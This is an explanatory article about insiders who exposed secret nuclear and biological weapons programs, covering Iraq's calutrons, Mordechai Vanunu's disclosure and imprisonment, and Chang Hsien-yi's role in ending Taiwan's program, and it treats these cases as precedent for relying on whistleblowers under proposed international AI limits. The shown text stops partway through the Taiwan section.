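# State retaliation against insiders who expose national weapons programs

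## What insiders can reveal about secret weapons programs, and how states punish them

Some of what outsiders know about secret nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs came from insiders, the people who worked in those programs or directed them. Since the 1980s insiders have taken what they knew to newspapers, foreign governments and international inspectors. Their states have dismissed, prosecuted, imprisoned, abducted or killed some of them, while others escaped and lived safely abroad. The best-known insider is probably Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's nuclear weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986 and then spent 18 years in prison.

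Since 2024, several proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence have relied on whistleblowers to help expose governments that develop AI in secret. The cases of insiders who exposed weapons programs are the closest precedent for judging whether that could work.

### What satellites and inspectors miss

Weapons programs are large, but they can be hidden or disguised as civilian work. Fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and the Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons program behind a civilian front. Uranium enrichment plants can fit underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building. Satellite photographs show the outside of a site, such as its roofs, roads and power lines. Inspectors can go inside, but mostly at sites the state has declared.

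Iraq in the 1980s is a good example because inspectors could later compare what they found there with what outsiders had believed. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from making nuclear weapons, and it accepted visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks on nuclear material. The agency regularly inspected two reactors at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site. Davis and Kay, who served on the inspection teams that entered after the 1991 Gulf War, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraqi engineers built several generations of calutrons at the same site. A calutron uses a strong magnetic field to bend a beam of uranium ions, separating the lighter atoms that a bomb needs from the heavier ones.

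The inspectors' job covered the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, not the other buildings on the site. The agency could demand a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no government had asked for one in Iraq. In November 1991 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the agency's reports had shown no significant diversion of the material under its watch, but that Iraq had still evaded the system (Hansard, 1991).

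Intelligence agencies did little better. During the war American planners thought a large complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. It had no air defences or rings of fencing, and its power came in by an underground line. After a stray mission put a few rockets into the largest building, reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The Americans realised that the site was important but still did not know what it was for. It was built for calutrons. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that American analysts had already discounted these because the United States had found them slow and inefficient in the 1940s.

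In May 1991, while the first UN team was in the country, an Iraqi fled and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project. Davis and Kay write that his testimony made it much easier to work out the purpose of Tarmiya and of its twin at Ash Sharqat, 500 km away. Tarmiya was designed to produce 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs, although only 8 of its 70 planned separators were running when the war began. By late September, a Pentagon official told the New York Times, at least three Iraqis with detailed knowledge of the program had reached allied intelligence services. A tip from one of them had sent inspectors to the Baghdad office building, and the room inside it, where the program's records were kept.

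The engineer did not uncover the program alone. Bombers had already hit both plants, and the layout of the main hall at Tarmiya suggested calutrons once inspectors could walk around it. He revealed the purpose of the buildings, which outsiders had misread. Inspection can also succeed without an insider. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, recounts how the IAEA's own investigations showed in 1992 that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. But those inspectors had a declaration to check, whereas Iraq's calutrons were not in any declaration.

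### What three treaties forbid, and what they check

Three treaties set most of the rules that secret weapons programs break, and each handles verification (checking that parties comply) differently.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from handing nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them, according to the text in the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. All other members promise not to make or receive such weapons, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. For the first twenty years, the agency in practice checked declared material at declared facilities, the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Iraq exposed the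 flaw in this approach, and in 1997 the agency's board approved an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places in the states that accept it. Hans Blix, who ran the agency at the time, conceded that no system could give absolute assurance against hidden activity.

India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Conversation's *A new nuclear arms race is accelerating* (2026). Israel therefore did not violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons, and the IAEA had no general right to search for them.

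The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and now has 189 member states. They undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they hold. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can consult it or, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 (Dando and Whitby, 2025). Its ambassador argued that verification methods suited to other weapons do not work for biological ones.

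Verification returned to the agenda in 2022. At the end of August 2026, CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that delegates had settled most of a draft report but had five working days left, in December, to finish it. The draft's verification passage lists topics for possible further discussion, so even agreement in December would probably not create an inspectorate by itself.

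The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much stricter. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks and production plants under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspectors also visit parts of the civilian chemical industry. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. If a member suspects that another has undeclared stockpiles, it can demand a challenge inspection. The inspection can be blocked only by a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council, according to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019). No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first two decades.

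All three treaties govern the rights and duties of states. A chemist who knows of a hidden nerve-agent plant cannot demand a challenge inspection, and a microbiologist cannot lodge a complaint with the Security Council. Each needs a government or a newspaper to take up the report.

### Whistleblowers, defectors and spies

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing to the press, an official body or the public, whether or not they leave the country. A defector leaves for another state and tells it what they know, for reasons such as conscience, fear, money or a quarrel with a superior. A recruited spy stays at work and passes secrets to a foreign intelligence service, which directs the spying and often pays for it. People move between these roles. A spy may defect when discovery looks close, and a whistleblower who has to flee may end up telling a foreign service far more than they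 told the press. By this definition, the Iraqis of 1991 were defectors, because they went to intelligence agencies rather than the public.

The accused state usually calls all of these insiders traitors. Secrecy offences generally depend on whether someone passed protected information to a person with no right to it, and a good motive may at best shorten the sentence. Israel convicted Vanunu of treason and espionage although he had gone to a newspaper. Publication also reaches foreign intelligence services as surely as a secret meeting would, and security officials cannot easily know what else the insider passed on in private. Calling the insider a traitor also helps the government by shifting attention from the program to the person, which lets it avoid discussing whether the claims are true.

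Every government with an army keeps some secrets for good reasons, and a weapons designer who decides alone what to publish could help another country build the same weapon. The argument for secrecy is strongest where the program breaks no treaty, as in Israel's case. It is much weaker where the program does break one, as the Soviet biological weapons program did, because the secrecy law then protects the breach. But none of the three treaties gives an insider a defence in a domestic court, so this difference may matter little at trial.

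### How states retaliate

Retaliation means any harm that a state does to an insider or their family because of a disclosure. States have used these means, roughly in order of severity:

- Dismissal takes away the salary and the security clearance, and usually any prospect of similar work elsewhere.
- Secrecy law makes the disclosure itself a crime, whatever it revealed. This has a cost for the state, since prosecuting someone for leaking a secret comes close to confirming that the secret is true.
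- In a closed trial the court hears the case without press or public, so the defendant cannot use the courtroom to describe the program a second time.
- An exit ban withholds a passport or forbids travel, sometimes for years after a sentence ends, and keeps the insider away from foreign reporters and investigators.
- Pressure on family works on insiders who are out of reach: the state questions, dismisses or detains the relatives who stayed behind.
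- Abduction abroad lets a state skip extradition, which a foreign court might refuse. Agents seize the insider in another country and bring them home for trial.
- Killing, whether by execution at home or by covert attack abroad, ends the testimony and warns colleagues.

Much of the effect of retaliation falls on insiders who have not yet spoken out. When news of the Iraqi engineer's flight got out in June 1991, an American official complained to the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Baghdad might put its remaining nuclear scientists under close surveillance, making them harder to contact. At least two more Iraqis had escaped by September, so the precautions, if Iraq took them, did not stop everyone. Milder measures, such as dismissing a scientist who raises doubts with a superior, seldom make the news abroad, so the known cases lean towards insiders who had already got their story out.

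### Four steps from knowledge to action

A disclosure can change something only if the insider decides to speak, gets the message or themselves out, and is believed, and if someone then acts on it.

Insiders can decide whether to expose a program only if they understand what their work is for. Secret programs rely on compartmentalization, which limits each person to the information their job requires, so a technician who machines one component may not know that it belongs to a weapon. Those who do understand weigh conscience, loyalty, ambition and the penalties described above, and most presumably stay silent.

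Insiders need opportunity as much as courage to get out. A passport, a conference abroad or a roll of film may be enough. The Iraqi engineer left a country that had just lost a war and was hosting UN inspectors, and few governments are so exposed in peacetime.

Insiders who get out may still not be believed, and experts can be the hardest to persuade. Davis and Kay recall that even after inspectors had begun to understand how important calutrons were to Iraq, some specialists found it hard to accept that the country had staked so much on them. A claim that can be checked is more likely to be believed than one that rests on the insider's word. The tip about the records room, for example, named a place inspectors could visit. Intelligence services try to get similar detail by systematically questioning defectors, which is called debriefing, and comparing their answers with photographs, purchase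 records and other defectors' accounts.

Action was unusually easy in Iraq because the cease-fire terms gave inspectors, on paper, unlimited access to any facility, and the Security Council backed them when Iraqi guards turned them away. It is harder under the ordinary treaties. Before 1991, Davis and Kay write, the IAEA had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, and it would probably have refused a tip of this kind if offered one. Its board has since confirmed the agency's right to use all relevant information about a state. The OPCW is more constrained. Its Director-General reminded members in October 2025 that his staff cannot open an investigation on their own initiative when someone alleges chemical weapons use (OPCW, 2025). A member state has to request one, and it may have trade or alliance reasons not to.

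Since each step depends on the one before, the chances multiply. An insider with even odds at every step would succeed about one time in sixteen. But a large program has many insiders, and only one has to succeed. Davis and Kay put the staff of Iraq's program at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Yet Iraq began work on calutrons in 1982, and for nine years no report from any of them changed the minds of outside experts.

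## Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's nuclear weapons, 1986 to 2026

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician, convinced outside experts that Israel had about ten times as many nuclear weapons as they had thought. Most of them already suspected that it had some. Vanunu brought photographs and figures from the production line, and physicists could test whether these were consistent. No Iraqi insider before the Gulf War managed to change outside experts' minds about what Iraq had built.

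### The underground plant at Dimona

Vanunu moved to Israel from Morocco as a child. In 1976 he joined the Negev Nuclear Research Center, near the desert town of Dimona, and the next year he started work in Machon 2, a part of the site that few employees entered. Workers there dissolved used uranium fuel from the reactor, separated out the plutonium that had formed in it, and shaped the plutonium into bomb parts. According to The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986), the article based on his disclosure, the plant lay beneath an unremarkable, little-used building, which had hidden it from spy satellites and from visiting inspectors in the 1960s. It had been running for more than two decades.

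Dimona had about 2,700 employees, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of the bomb, which bases the figure on Vanunu's description. Only about 150 of them worked in Machon 2, which required a special pass. Because of staff turnover over twenty years, probably many more had worked there at some time, but Vanunu is the only one known to have gone to the press. Although few people were allowed into Machon 2, Vanunu moved between jobs there and saw several stages of the process.

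The security office was watching Vanunu well before he took any photographs. In *40 years later*, an anniversary account for an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, Hall (2026) records that he opposed Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon and campaigned for equal rights for Arab citizens while studying part-time at the university in Beersheba. He had travelled to North America, which his employer did not allow. In 1984 security officers questioned him three times, once after a trip to France. The Sunday Times reported that his contacts with Arab students from the West Bank had worried them.

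Early in 1985 the Dimona centre laid Vanunu off, but his trade union got him his job back. He smuggled in a camera only after he was reinstated. Bianet's *Vanunu'yu hatırlama zamanı*, a Turkish column of March 2026, puts the number of photographs at 57, while the Sunday Times reported more than 60. Some showed a control room and what appeared to be models of bomb components.

According to Hall, Vanunu resigned on 27 October 1985, but the newspaper reported that the centre made him redundant in November, along with 180 others, to save money. Although the security office had questioned him three times, he left one of the most secret buildings in Israel with rolls of film, and then left the country.

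According to Al Jazeera's *كاشف أسرار ديمونة*, Vanunu said in an interview after his release in 2004 that he had understood the risk from the start and considered it a moral duty to reveal what he knew. He wanted Israel to dismantle its whole arsenal, not just close the old reactor, and he did not regret what he had done.

### How the newspaper checked him

By the summer of 1986 Vanunu was in Australia. Peter Hounam, a reporter on the Sunday Times, spent two weeks in Sydney going over his information with him and then took him to London. The paper had good reason to be careful, because it had recently published diaries of Adolf Hitler that turned out to be fakes, and a false story about Israel's nuclear weapons could have done it as much damage.

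Reporters questioned Vanunu for four weeks and brought in Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist who had worked at Aldermaston, Britain's weapons laboratory, to look for scientific mistakes in his story. Barnaby found that Vanunu knew the techniques in the detail one would expect of someone who had used them. He was most impressed that the flow rates, the speeds at which liquid moved through the plant, matched the amounts of plutonium Vanunu said it produced.

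Theodore Taylor, an American who had designed bombs and later run the Pentagon's weapons testing, studied the photographs and a transcript. He concluded that Israel had been a full nuclear weapons state for at least ten years and that its program was more advanced than any earlier report had suggested. Several British scientists agreed but asked the paper not to name them because they held sensitive jobs. Israel would not comment on the evidence but confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona.

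These were strong tests of whether Vanunu had worked in a plutonium plant and understood it, because a hoaxer would have needed expert help to invent production figures that survived Barnaby's questions. They were much weaker tests of the arsenal's size. No photograph showed a store of finished warheads, so the scientists had to calculate the number.

Vanunu also claimed that Israel was enriching uranium at Dimona with lasers and centrifuges, but he had no access to the enrichment areas, as Glaser and Miller (2011) point out in a study of Dimona's plutonium production. His evidence on the plutonium line therefore deserves more weight than his evidence on enrichment, though many later summaries do not distinguish between the two.

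### From plutonium to a warhead count

A reprocessing plant's annual plutonium output equals the volume of liquid it processes each day, multiplied by the liquid's plutonium concentration and the number of days the plant runs that year. The Sunday Times calculated an output of 40 kg a year, enough for ten bombs, which implies 4 kg in each. Over 20 years that would come to 800 kg, or 200 bombs. The newspaper reported that Israel had assembled at least 100 weapons and perhaps as many as 200. The lower figure presumably allows for slower production in the early years.

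France built the reactor to run at 26 megawatts, and the Sunday Times's scientists thought that Israel had since raised it to about 150. Plutonium output rises roughly in line with power, so if 150 megawatts gives 40 kg a year, 26 megawatts gives about 7 kg, which is not enough for two bombs. Israel's total plutonium therefore depends heavily on when it raised the power, and by how much. Vanunu started in 1977 and worked in the reprocessing plant, not the reactor, so he could say little about the 1960s from experience.

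At 40 kg of plutonium a year, Dimona would have made 320 kg during Vanunu's eight years there, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Plutonium Production*, and less if the reactor shut down at times or ran at lower power. Vanunu reported about 4.4 kg of plutonium per bomb, so 320 kg would be enough for roughly 70 bombs. The rest of the estimated 100 to 200 depends on assumptions about the years before he arrived.

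Other writers have drawn different totals from Vanunu's account. Bianet's column estimates about 150 weapons, based on 30 kg a year and about 4 kg a weapon, which would take twenty years of production. Hall also writes of enough material for up to 150. Several production rates have circulated since 1986, most of them based on rough calculations by the scientists who helped the newspaper.

The best-known current estimate, about 90 warheads, is lower than all of these. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeated it in November 2026 in a new edition of its survey of Israel's arsenal. Horovitz's report for The Times of Israel, *Israel has some 90 nuclear bombs*, compared it with the 1986 newspaper figure of more than 100. The arsenal now appears to be smaller than the low end of the 100 to 200 warheads that outsiders estimated in 1986, although Israel has had forty more years to expand it.

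Part of the difference comes from how researchers at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists convert plutonium to warheads. They start from an outside estimate that Israel had accumulated 800 to 1,000 kg of plutonium by the beginning of 2025, enough for 160 to 250 warheads at 4 to 5 kg each. But they consider total plutonium a misleading guide to the number of weapons. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, they reason that Israel probably keeps part of its plutonium as a strategic reserve, has a limited number of aircraft and missiles that can carry nuclear weapons, and needs only so many warheads for its war plans. The National, an Emirati newspaper, reports that the forces they count include up to 50 Jericho missiles and perhaps one or two squadrons of F-16 aircraft. The Bulletin's *Nuclear Notebook* (2022) had used the same method and also reached roughly 90 warheads.

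By contrast, the scientists in 1986 assumed that Israel turned its plutonium into bombs as it was produced. They had no count of Israel's launchers to compare with the total, and Vanunu could not have given them one.

The plutonium figures do not match either. If Dimona had made 40 kg a year for 20 years, Israel would have had 800 kg in 1986, which is the low estimate for its total production by 2025. Another 39 years at that rate would have brought the total above 2,300 kg. The 2025 estimate implies an average of about 13 to 17 kg a year over some sixty years. Either the scientists overestimated the early output or the reactor has since run much more slowly, and probably both are true to some extent. Outsiders cannot determine how much each contributed because, as SIPRI notes, the public knows little about the reactor's power or operating history.

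The sceptics' doubts about the type of weapon have also gained some support. The Sunday Times thought Israel had almost certainly begun making thermonuclear bombs, in which a first nuclear explosion sets off a second, much larger one. The Bulletin's researchers do not rule this out but think Israel has single-stage weapons, with a little fusion fuel in the core to increase the yield. The fusion materials Vanunu described are consistent with either design.

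The figure of 90 warheads is still an estimate. It depends on a guess about how many warheads Israel wants for each missile and aircraft, and the guess could be wrong. Esin (2020), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, found published estimates ranging from 80 to 400. Vanunu's evidence is good on the plant's existence and chemistry, fairly good on its output while he worked there, and poor on the number of bombs, the figure that made the headlines.

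### Rome

While the reporters were still checking Vanunu's story, a woman who called herself Cindy befriended him in London. She posed as an American tourist but worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. On 30 September 1986 she persuaded him to fly to Rome with her. Israeli agents drugged him there and took him to Israel by sea.

The paper knew only that Vanunu had vanished. At the editor's conference on Saturday 4 October, several executives wanted to delay the story or drop it. According to the memoirs of the editor, Andrew Neil, quoted in Hounam's *Mordechai Vanunu*, the political columnist Peter Jenkins was sure that it was a hoax, and others nodded. The loss of the only witness strengthened the doubters' case. Hounam argued that the disappearance was part of the story and that someone had probably kidnapped Vanunu. Neil ordered the front page and two inside pages cleared,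 and the paper published on 5 October, while Vanunu was still on the ship.

Neil has also claimed that the abduction persuaded other newspapers that had doubted the story, but the dates only partly support this. Israel did not admit to holding Vanunu until 9 November. The Institute for Palestine Studies' chronology *Sunday, October 5, 1986* cites reports on the story in the Washington Post of 6 October and the New York Times of 7 October, a month before the admission, when his whereabouts were still unknown. *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986), an article in MERIP's magazine on Middle Eastern politics, accepted Vanunu's account that November and cited the scientists he had convinced, not his arrest.

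But a newspaper can report a rival's scoop without believing it, and the chronology does not record how sceptical the two reports were. The abduction did provide evidence that physicists could not, because a government has little reason to kidnap a fantasist from a foreign capital and try him for treason. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, an article from the period, argues that bringing him to trial so promptly showed how seriously Israel took his story. Neil is probably right that the kidnapping removed doubts, though it did not create the coverage. It could confirm only that Vanunu had betrayed real secrets, not whether Israel had 100 warheads or 200.

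The operation failed to keep the secret because the reporters already had the photographs and four weeks of interviews. It did let Israel imprison Vanunu, which stopped him from giving more interviews and warned his former colleagues.

### The closed trial

Israel held Vanunu in secret for more than a month and, according to Hall, at first denied to British officials that it had him. Amnesty International's *Mordechai Vanunu* (1991) reports that he apparently confessed under interrogation during this period, and that his family could not visit until 7 December.

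About two months after his capture, Vanunu got around the secrecy by writing a message on his palm. As police drove him to court, he pressed his hand against the van window, where waiting photographers could read it: "Vanunu M was hijacked in Rome ITL 30.9.86 21:00", followed by his flight number.

Vanunu's trial opened in Jerusalem on 30 August 1987 and was entirely closed to the press and public. The main charges were assisting an enemy in war, which counts as treason and requires an intent to help that enemy, and aggravated espionage, which requires an intent to harm the security of the state. Vanunu had a lawyer but was not allowed to tell the judges how Israel had captured him. An Amnesty delegate travelled to Jerusalem for both the trial and the appeal but could not get into either.

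From outside, the prosecution's case looked weakest on intent. Vanunu had given his information to a newspaper and maintained that he wanted a public debate in Israel. He must have known that hostile governments would also read the story, but the court sat in secret, so outsiders could not follow how it concluded from this that he intended to help an enemy.

In March 1988 three judges convicted Vanunu on all counts and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported at the time that observers thought the sentence lenient, since each count carried a maximum of life. The judges said they had taken into account his full cooperation and the solitary confinement he had already endured and would probably continue to endure. His lawyers had asked for leniency because he had acted out of conviction, not for money. The judges replied that an ideological motive does not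 excuse a crime, and that people who commit crimes for ideological reasons are more dangerous than other offenders.

Vanunu appealed, again behind closed doors, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction and sentence in May 1989. As the hearing began, a group of Italian scientists called for clemency. Hundreds of people, including several Nobel Prize winners, had signed petitions for him. According to JTA's *Vanunu Appeal Opens in Israel As Italians Rally Behind Him* (1989), the physicist Franco Dupre told reporters that the case concerned every researcher in military work who feels bound to stop and tell the world about it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later proposed that treaties give such researchers legal protection.

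### Eleven years alone

Vanunu spent the first 11 years of his sentence in solitary confinement. In 1991, Amnesty reported that he had a single cell with its own shower and lavatory, and was allowed two hours of exercise a day, alone and out of sight of other prisoners. It said guards read his mail and closely watched his family's visits, which were limited to half an hour every two weeks or an hour once a month. Dupre claimed the prison had kept the lights on around the clock until foreign pressure led it to switch them off for eight hours a night. An Israeli member of parliament said the security services, not a court, had ordered his isolation, though courts did review the order and rejected his petitions in July and August 1991.

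Officials justified Vanunu's isolation by saying that other inmates might attack him and that he might reveal more secrets. Israeli judges divided those secrets into two groups. The first was anything he knew about the nuclear program and had not yet disclosed, though he denied there was anything left. The second was the story of his abduction, which Israel treated as a state secret and he openly said he would tell.

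Israel has a serious argument for punishing Vanunu. He deliberately broke an agreement to keep secrets, and those secrets concerned what Israel regarded as its last defence in a region where most of its neighbours had at some time sworn to destroy it. His disclosure also exposed no treaty violation. Nearly all nuclear-armed states would prosecute an employee who published photographs from inside a bomb factory.

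In 1991 Amnesty declined to judge what Vanunu had done and accepted that international law lets governments protect information they have legitimately classified. But it argued that isolating him for so long was cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which international law forbids whatever the reason. It also rejected the use of isolation to hide his kidnapping, since the kidnapping was itself illegal. Other prisoners whom Israel had convicted of espionage were not held in isolation, which made it hard to believe that security required it for Vanunu.

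That last comparison seems to me the hardest for Israel to answer.

The remaining reasons for isolating him are the fear that other inmates would attack him and the wish to keep the abduction quiet. The prison could have addressed the first by choosing carefully which inmates he mixed with.

### Restrictions since 2004

Israel released Vanunu on 21 April 2004, after he had served his full 18-year sentence, and immediately placed him under a renewable order that barred him from leaving the country, speaking to foreigners without permission, entering an embassy or going within 500 metres of a border crossing or airport. He also had to report any change of address. In May 2010 he went back to prison for three months for contact with foreigners and for trying to attend Christmas Mass in Bethlehem, and spent 11 weeks of it in isolation, according to Amnesty International (2014). By then Amnesty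 had dropped its earlier caution, and its *Vanunu case* called him a prisoner of conscience and demanded his unconditional release.

Vanunu has been unable to leave Israel legally. Norway, Sweden and Ireland rejected his asylum requests because he had not applied from within their territory, which Israel's travel ban prevents him from reaching. In 2015 he married a Norwegian professor and applied to join her in Norway, but Israel kept the ban in place.

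The restrictions appear to still be in force. Hall wrote in September 2026 that Israel does not allow Vanunu to leave or to speak to foreigners, and that it monitors his phone and internet use. The last renewal she dates was in July 2024, when he posted that the authorities had extended everything for another year. He added that he would write again only when he was free, and the account has since disappeared.

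Israel says it restricts Vanunu because he would disclose more secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this in December 2019, finding it nearly certain that he would publish what he knew if the state lifted the restrictions. Vanunu has always replied that he told the newspaper everything in 1986. Amnesty called the security argument ludicrous and the restrictions vindictive, because his information was about 30 years old and had long been public.

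Amnesty is very probably right about the technical details, since a description of a 1985 production line can hardly help anyone much today. Israel may have a different worry, which its courts have not spelled out, that a free Vanunu could speak to foreign parliaments and on television as a witness to weapons it does not admit to having, even though his facts are old. That would explain why the restrictions have outlasted the value of the secrets, but it is a poor legal ground for confining a man who has served his sentence.

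### What changed, and what did not

On the day the story appeared, Prime Minister Shimon Peres told his cabinet that Israel would "not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the area", according to JTA's *Peres* (1986). The foreign ministry issued the same sentence, which was already Israel's standard formula and which officials still use. Israel's policy, usually called nuclear ambiguity, is neither to confirm nor to deny that it has the bomb.

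No inspections followed, because Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Dimona reactor remains outside IAEA safeguards. It is well past its intended life of about 40 years, and Israeli officials reportedly want to run it until 2040. Satellite pictures show the largest construction project there in decades.

Vanunu told the United States, Israel's main ally, little that it did not already know. American intelligence agencies had jointly concluded in 1974 that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons, though Washington kept their estimate secret until 2008. So the governments best placed to press Israel knew the essential fact long before 1986 and had chosen not to act on it. Vanunu gave it to the public, along with details that researchers still use. Glaser and Miller based their 2011 estimate of Israel's plutonium on his data and on new calculations for the reactor.

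Vanunu's evidence resurfaced in Congress on 4 May 2026, two months into the joint US-Israeli war against Iran, when 30 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Their letter (Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro, 2026) cites Vanunu's photographs first among its evidence that Israel has nuclear weapons and adds that his account "has never been credibly refuted". The members asked what weapons Israel had, whether Dimona produced plutonium, and whether Israel had told Washington when it might use its nuclear weapons. Because Iran had already targeted Dimona with missiles, they also asked about the danger of radiation to Americans in the region.

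They also asked who had forbidden American officials to discuss the subject. In March an under-secretary of state had told Castro at a hearing that he could not answer a question on Israel's nuclear capabilities. The members offered to pass legislation if an admission would trigger American non-proliferation laws, as Congress had done for India. The offer suggests one practical reason for the silence, which is that acknowledging the weapons could have legal consequences.

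The Arms Control Association's *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (2026) described the letter as a rare congressional challenge to a long-standing policy. The letter did not change the administration's position. The State Department referred the members to the Israeli government for questions about Israel's capabilities. At a hearing on 3 June, Rubio conceded that most of the world assumes Israel has nuclear weapons, but said that Israel had never publicly admitted it and that American policy was not to discuss it that way either. Ynet reported the Bulletin's new estimate in November and noted that the Israeli censor had approved the details for publication.

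## Two insiders who got out safely: Chang Hsien-yi in 1988 and Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989

Vanunu gave his evidence to a newspaper, and Israel imprisoned him and kept its weapons. Over the next three years, two senior insiders took what they knew to foreign governments without telling the public. Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel and nuclear engineer, helped the United States shut down Taiwan's nuclear weapons program in 1988. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad laboratory, described the Soviet biological weapons program to the British in 1989. Neither man went to prison. Taiwan's program closed within a year, but the Soviet program continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

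### A source inside Taiwan's nuclear institute

Taiwan started working towards a bomb after China tested its first one in 1964. *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung's CNN interview with Chang, reports that Chiang Kai-shek launched a secret project under the Defense Ministry two years later. Chang joined it in 1967 as an army captain, and his superiors sent him to study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Officially, Taiwan's nuclear research was peaceful, but Chang said the students sent abroad all knew they were there to learn skills for weapons work.

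In 1969 or 1970 a man telephoned Chang at Oak Ridge, said he was with a company interested in nuclear power, and offered him lunch. Chang declined and learned only years later that the caller was from the CIA. He took a doctorate at the University of Tennessee, returned to Taiwan in 1977 and rose to be deputy director of the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, a national laboratory that did weapons research under civilian cover. When the CIA approached him again on a trip to the United States in 1980, he agreed to talk. The agency gave him a thorough lie-detector test, in case he was a double agent, and made him a regular informant in 1984.

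For the next four years, a CIA officer whom Chang knew as Mark met him every few months in safe houses around Taipei. Mark asked him to confirm intelligence from elsewhere, describe new projects at the institute and photograph sensitive documents. Chang was a recruited spy during those years and became a defector only when he left, though Cheung compares him to Vanunu and calls what he did whistle-blowing.

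Chang has said he helped the Americans partly because he believed Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's warning that Beijing would respond with force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. The 1986 Chernobyl accident hardened his view that the program had to stop. But in the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, he said the most important reason he agreed was the effort the Americans made to assure him that they would keep him safe.

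By the end of 1987, according to Farley's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), Chang's reports had become so specific that American officials thought Taiwanese intelligence could identify him as the source. A prosecution would have embarrassed both governments, so the CIA got him out of Taiwan.

Military officials could not leave Taiwan without permission. Chang sent his wife, Betty, and their three children to Japan first, telling her the trip was a test of how easily she could leave and how much luggage she could take. They flew on 8 January 1988, expecting to visit Tokyo Disneyland. The next day Chang flew to the United States on a false passport from the CIA, carrying some cash and a few belongings. In Tokyo a woman handed Betty a letter in which her husband told her she would never go back to Taiwan. She had not known that he worked for the CIA.

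The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Taiwanese newspapers speculated in March that Chang had fled with secret blueprints. He told the BBC that he had taken no documents, and he had little need to because he had been photographing them for years.

### How Washington closed the program

American officials had confronted Taiwan about its nuclear work several times before, without lasting success. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes these confrontations. In 1976 Washington protested about Taiwan's interest in reprocessing reactor fuel, and Taipei promised to stop all such activity. In early 1977 inspectors found suspicious work at the institute where Chang would later work, and the government agreed to American demands to redirect its research towards power generation. In 1978 an American team found signs of a secret uranium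 enrichment program, and Washington protested again.

Taiwan then went back to reprocessing. In the 1980s it was secretly building a fairly large plant to extract plutonium from the fuel of a Canadian-supplied research reactor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker. The reactor was under international inspection, and as late as March 1986 an American official dealing with its fuel described the safeguards as adequate (Negroponte (1986), in *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*). About 2,000 used rods were in storage then, and the reactor discharged another 180 a year. The official may have been right about the reactor, where inspectors could watch the rods, but the plant that would have processed them was somewhere else.

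How much Chang added to this is debatable. He told the BBC that the Americans already had the evidence and needed someone to corroborate it. Albright and Stricker conclude that he was not spying for the United States in the 1970s, so at least one other person probably was. The National Security Archive adds that West German diplomats and members of Taiwan's elite had passed on intelligence about the nuclear plans.

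Albright nevertheless told Cheung that Chang was the most crucial informant, because he gave Washington evidence that Taiwan could not deny. That seems right, because until then Taiwan's officials had always had a civilian explanation for whatever inspectors found, and the Americans did not know how to refute it. The officials would have explained away another suspicious building too, but Chang, as the institute's deputy director, could tell the Americans what each project was for.

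Taiwanese politics strongly influenced the timing. President Chiang Ching-kuo was dying, and the Reagan administration feared that General Hau Pei-tsun would take control and order the production of weapons. In 1985 Hau had told the institute to be ready to produce them within three to six months of a decision, about as long as the military thought Taiwan could hold out against a Chinese attack. Albright and Stricker write that the administration moved to end the program in 1987, before Chang left. Chiang died on 13 January 1988, four days after Chang's flight, and Washington presented its demands to his reform-minded successor, Lee Teng-hui.

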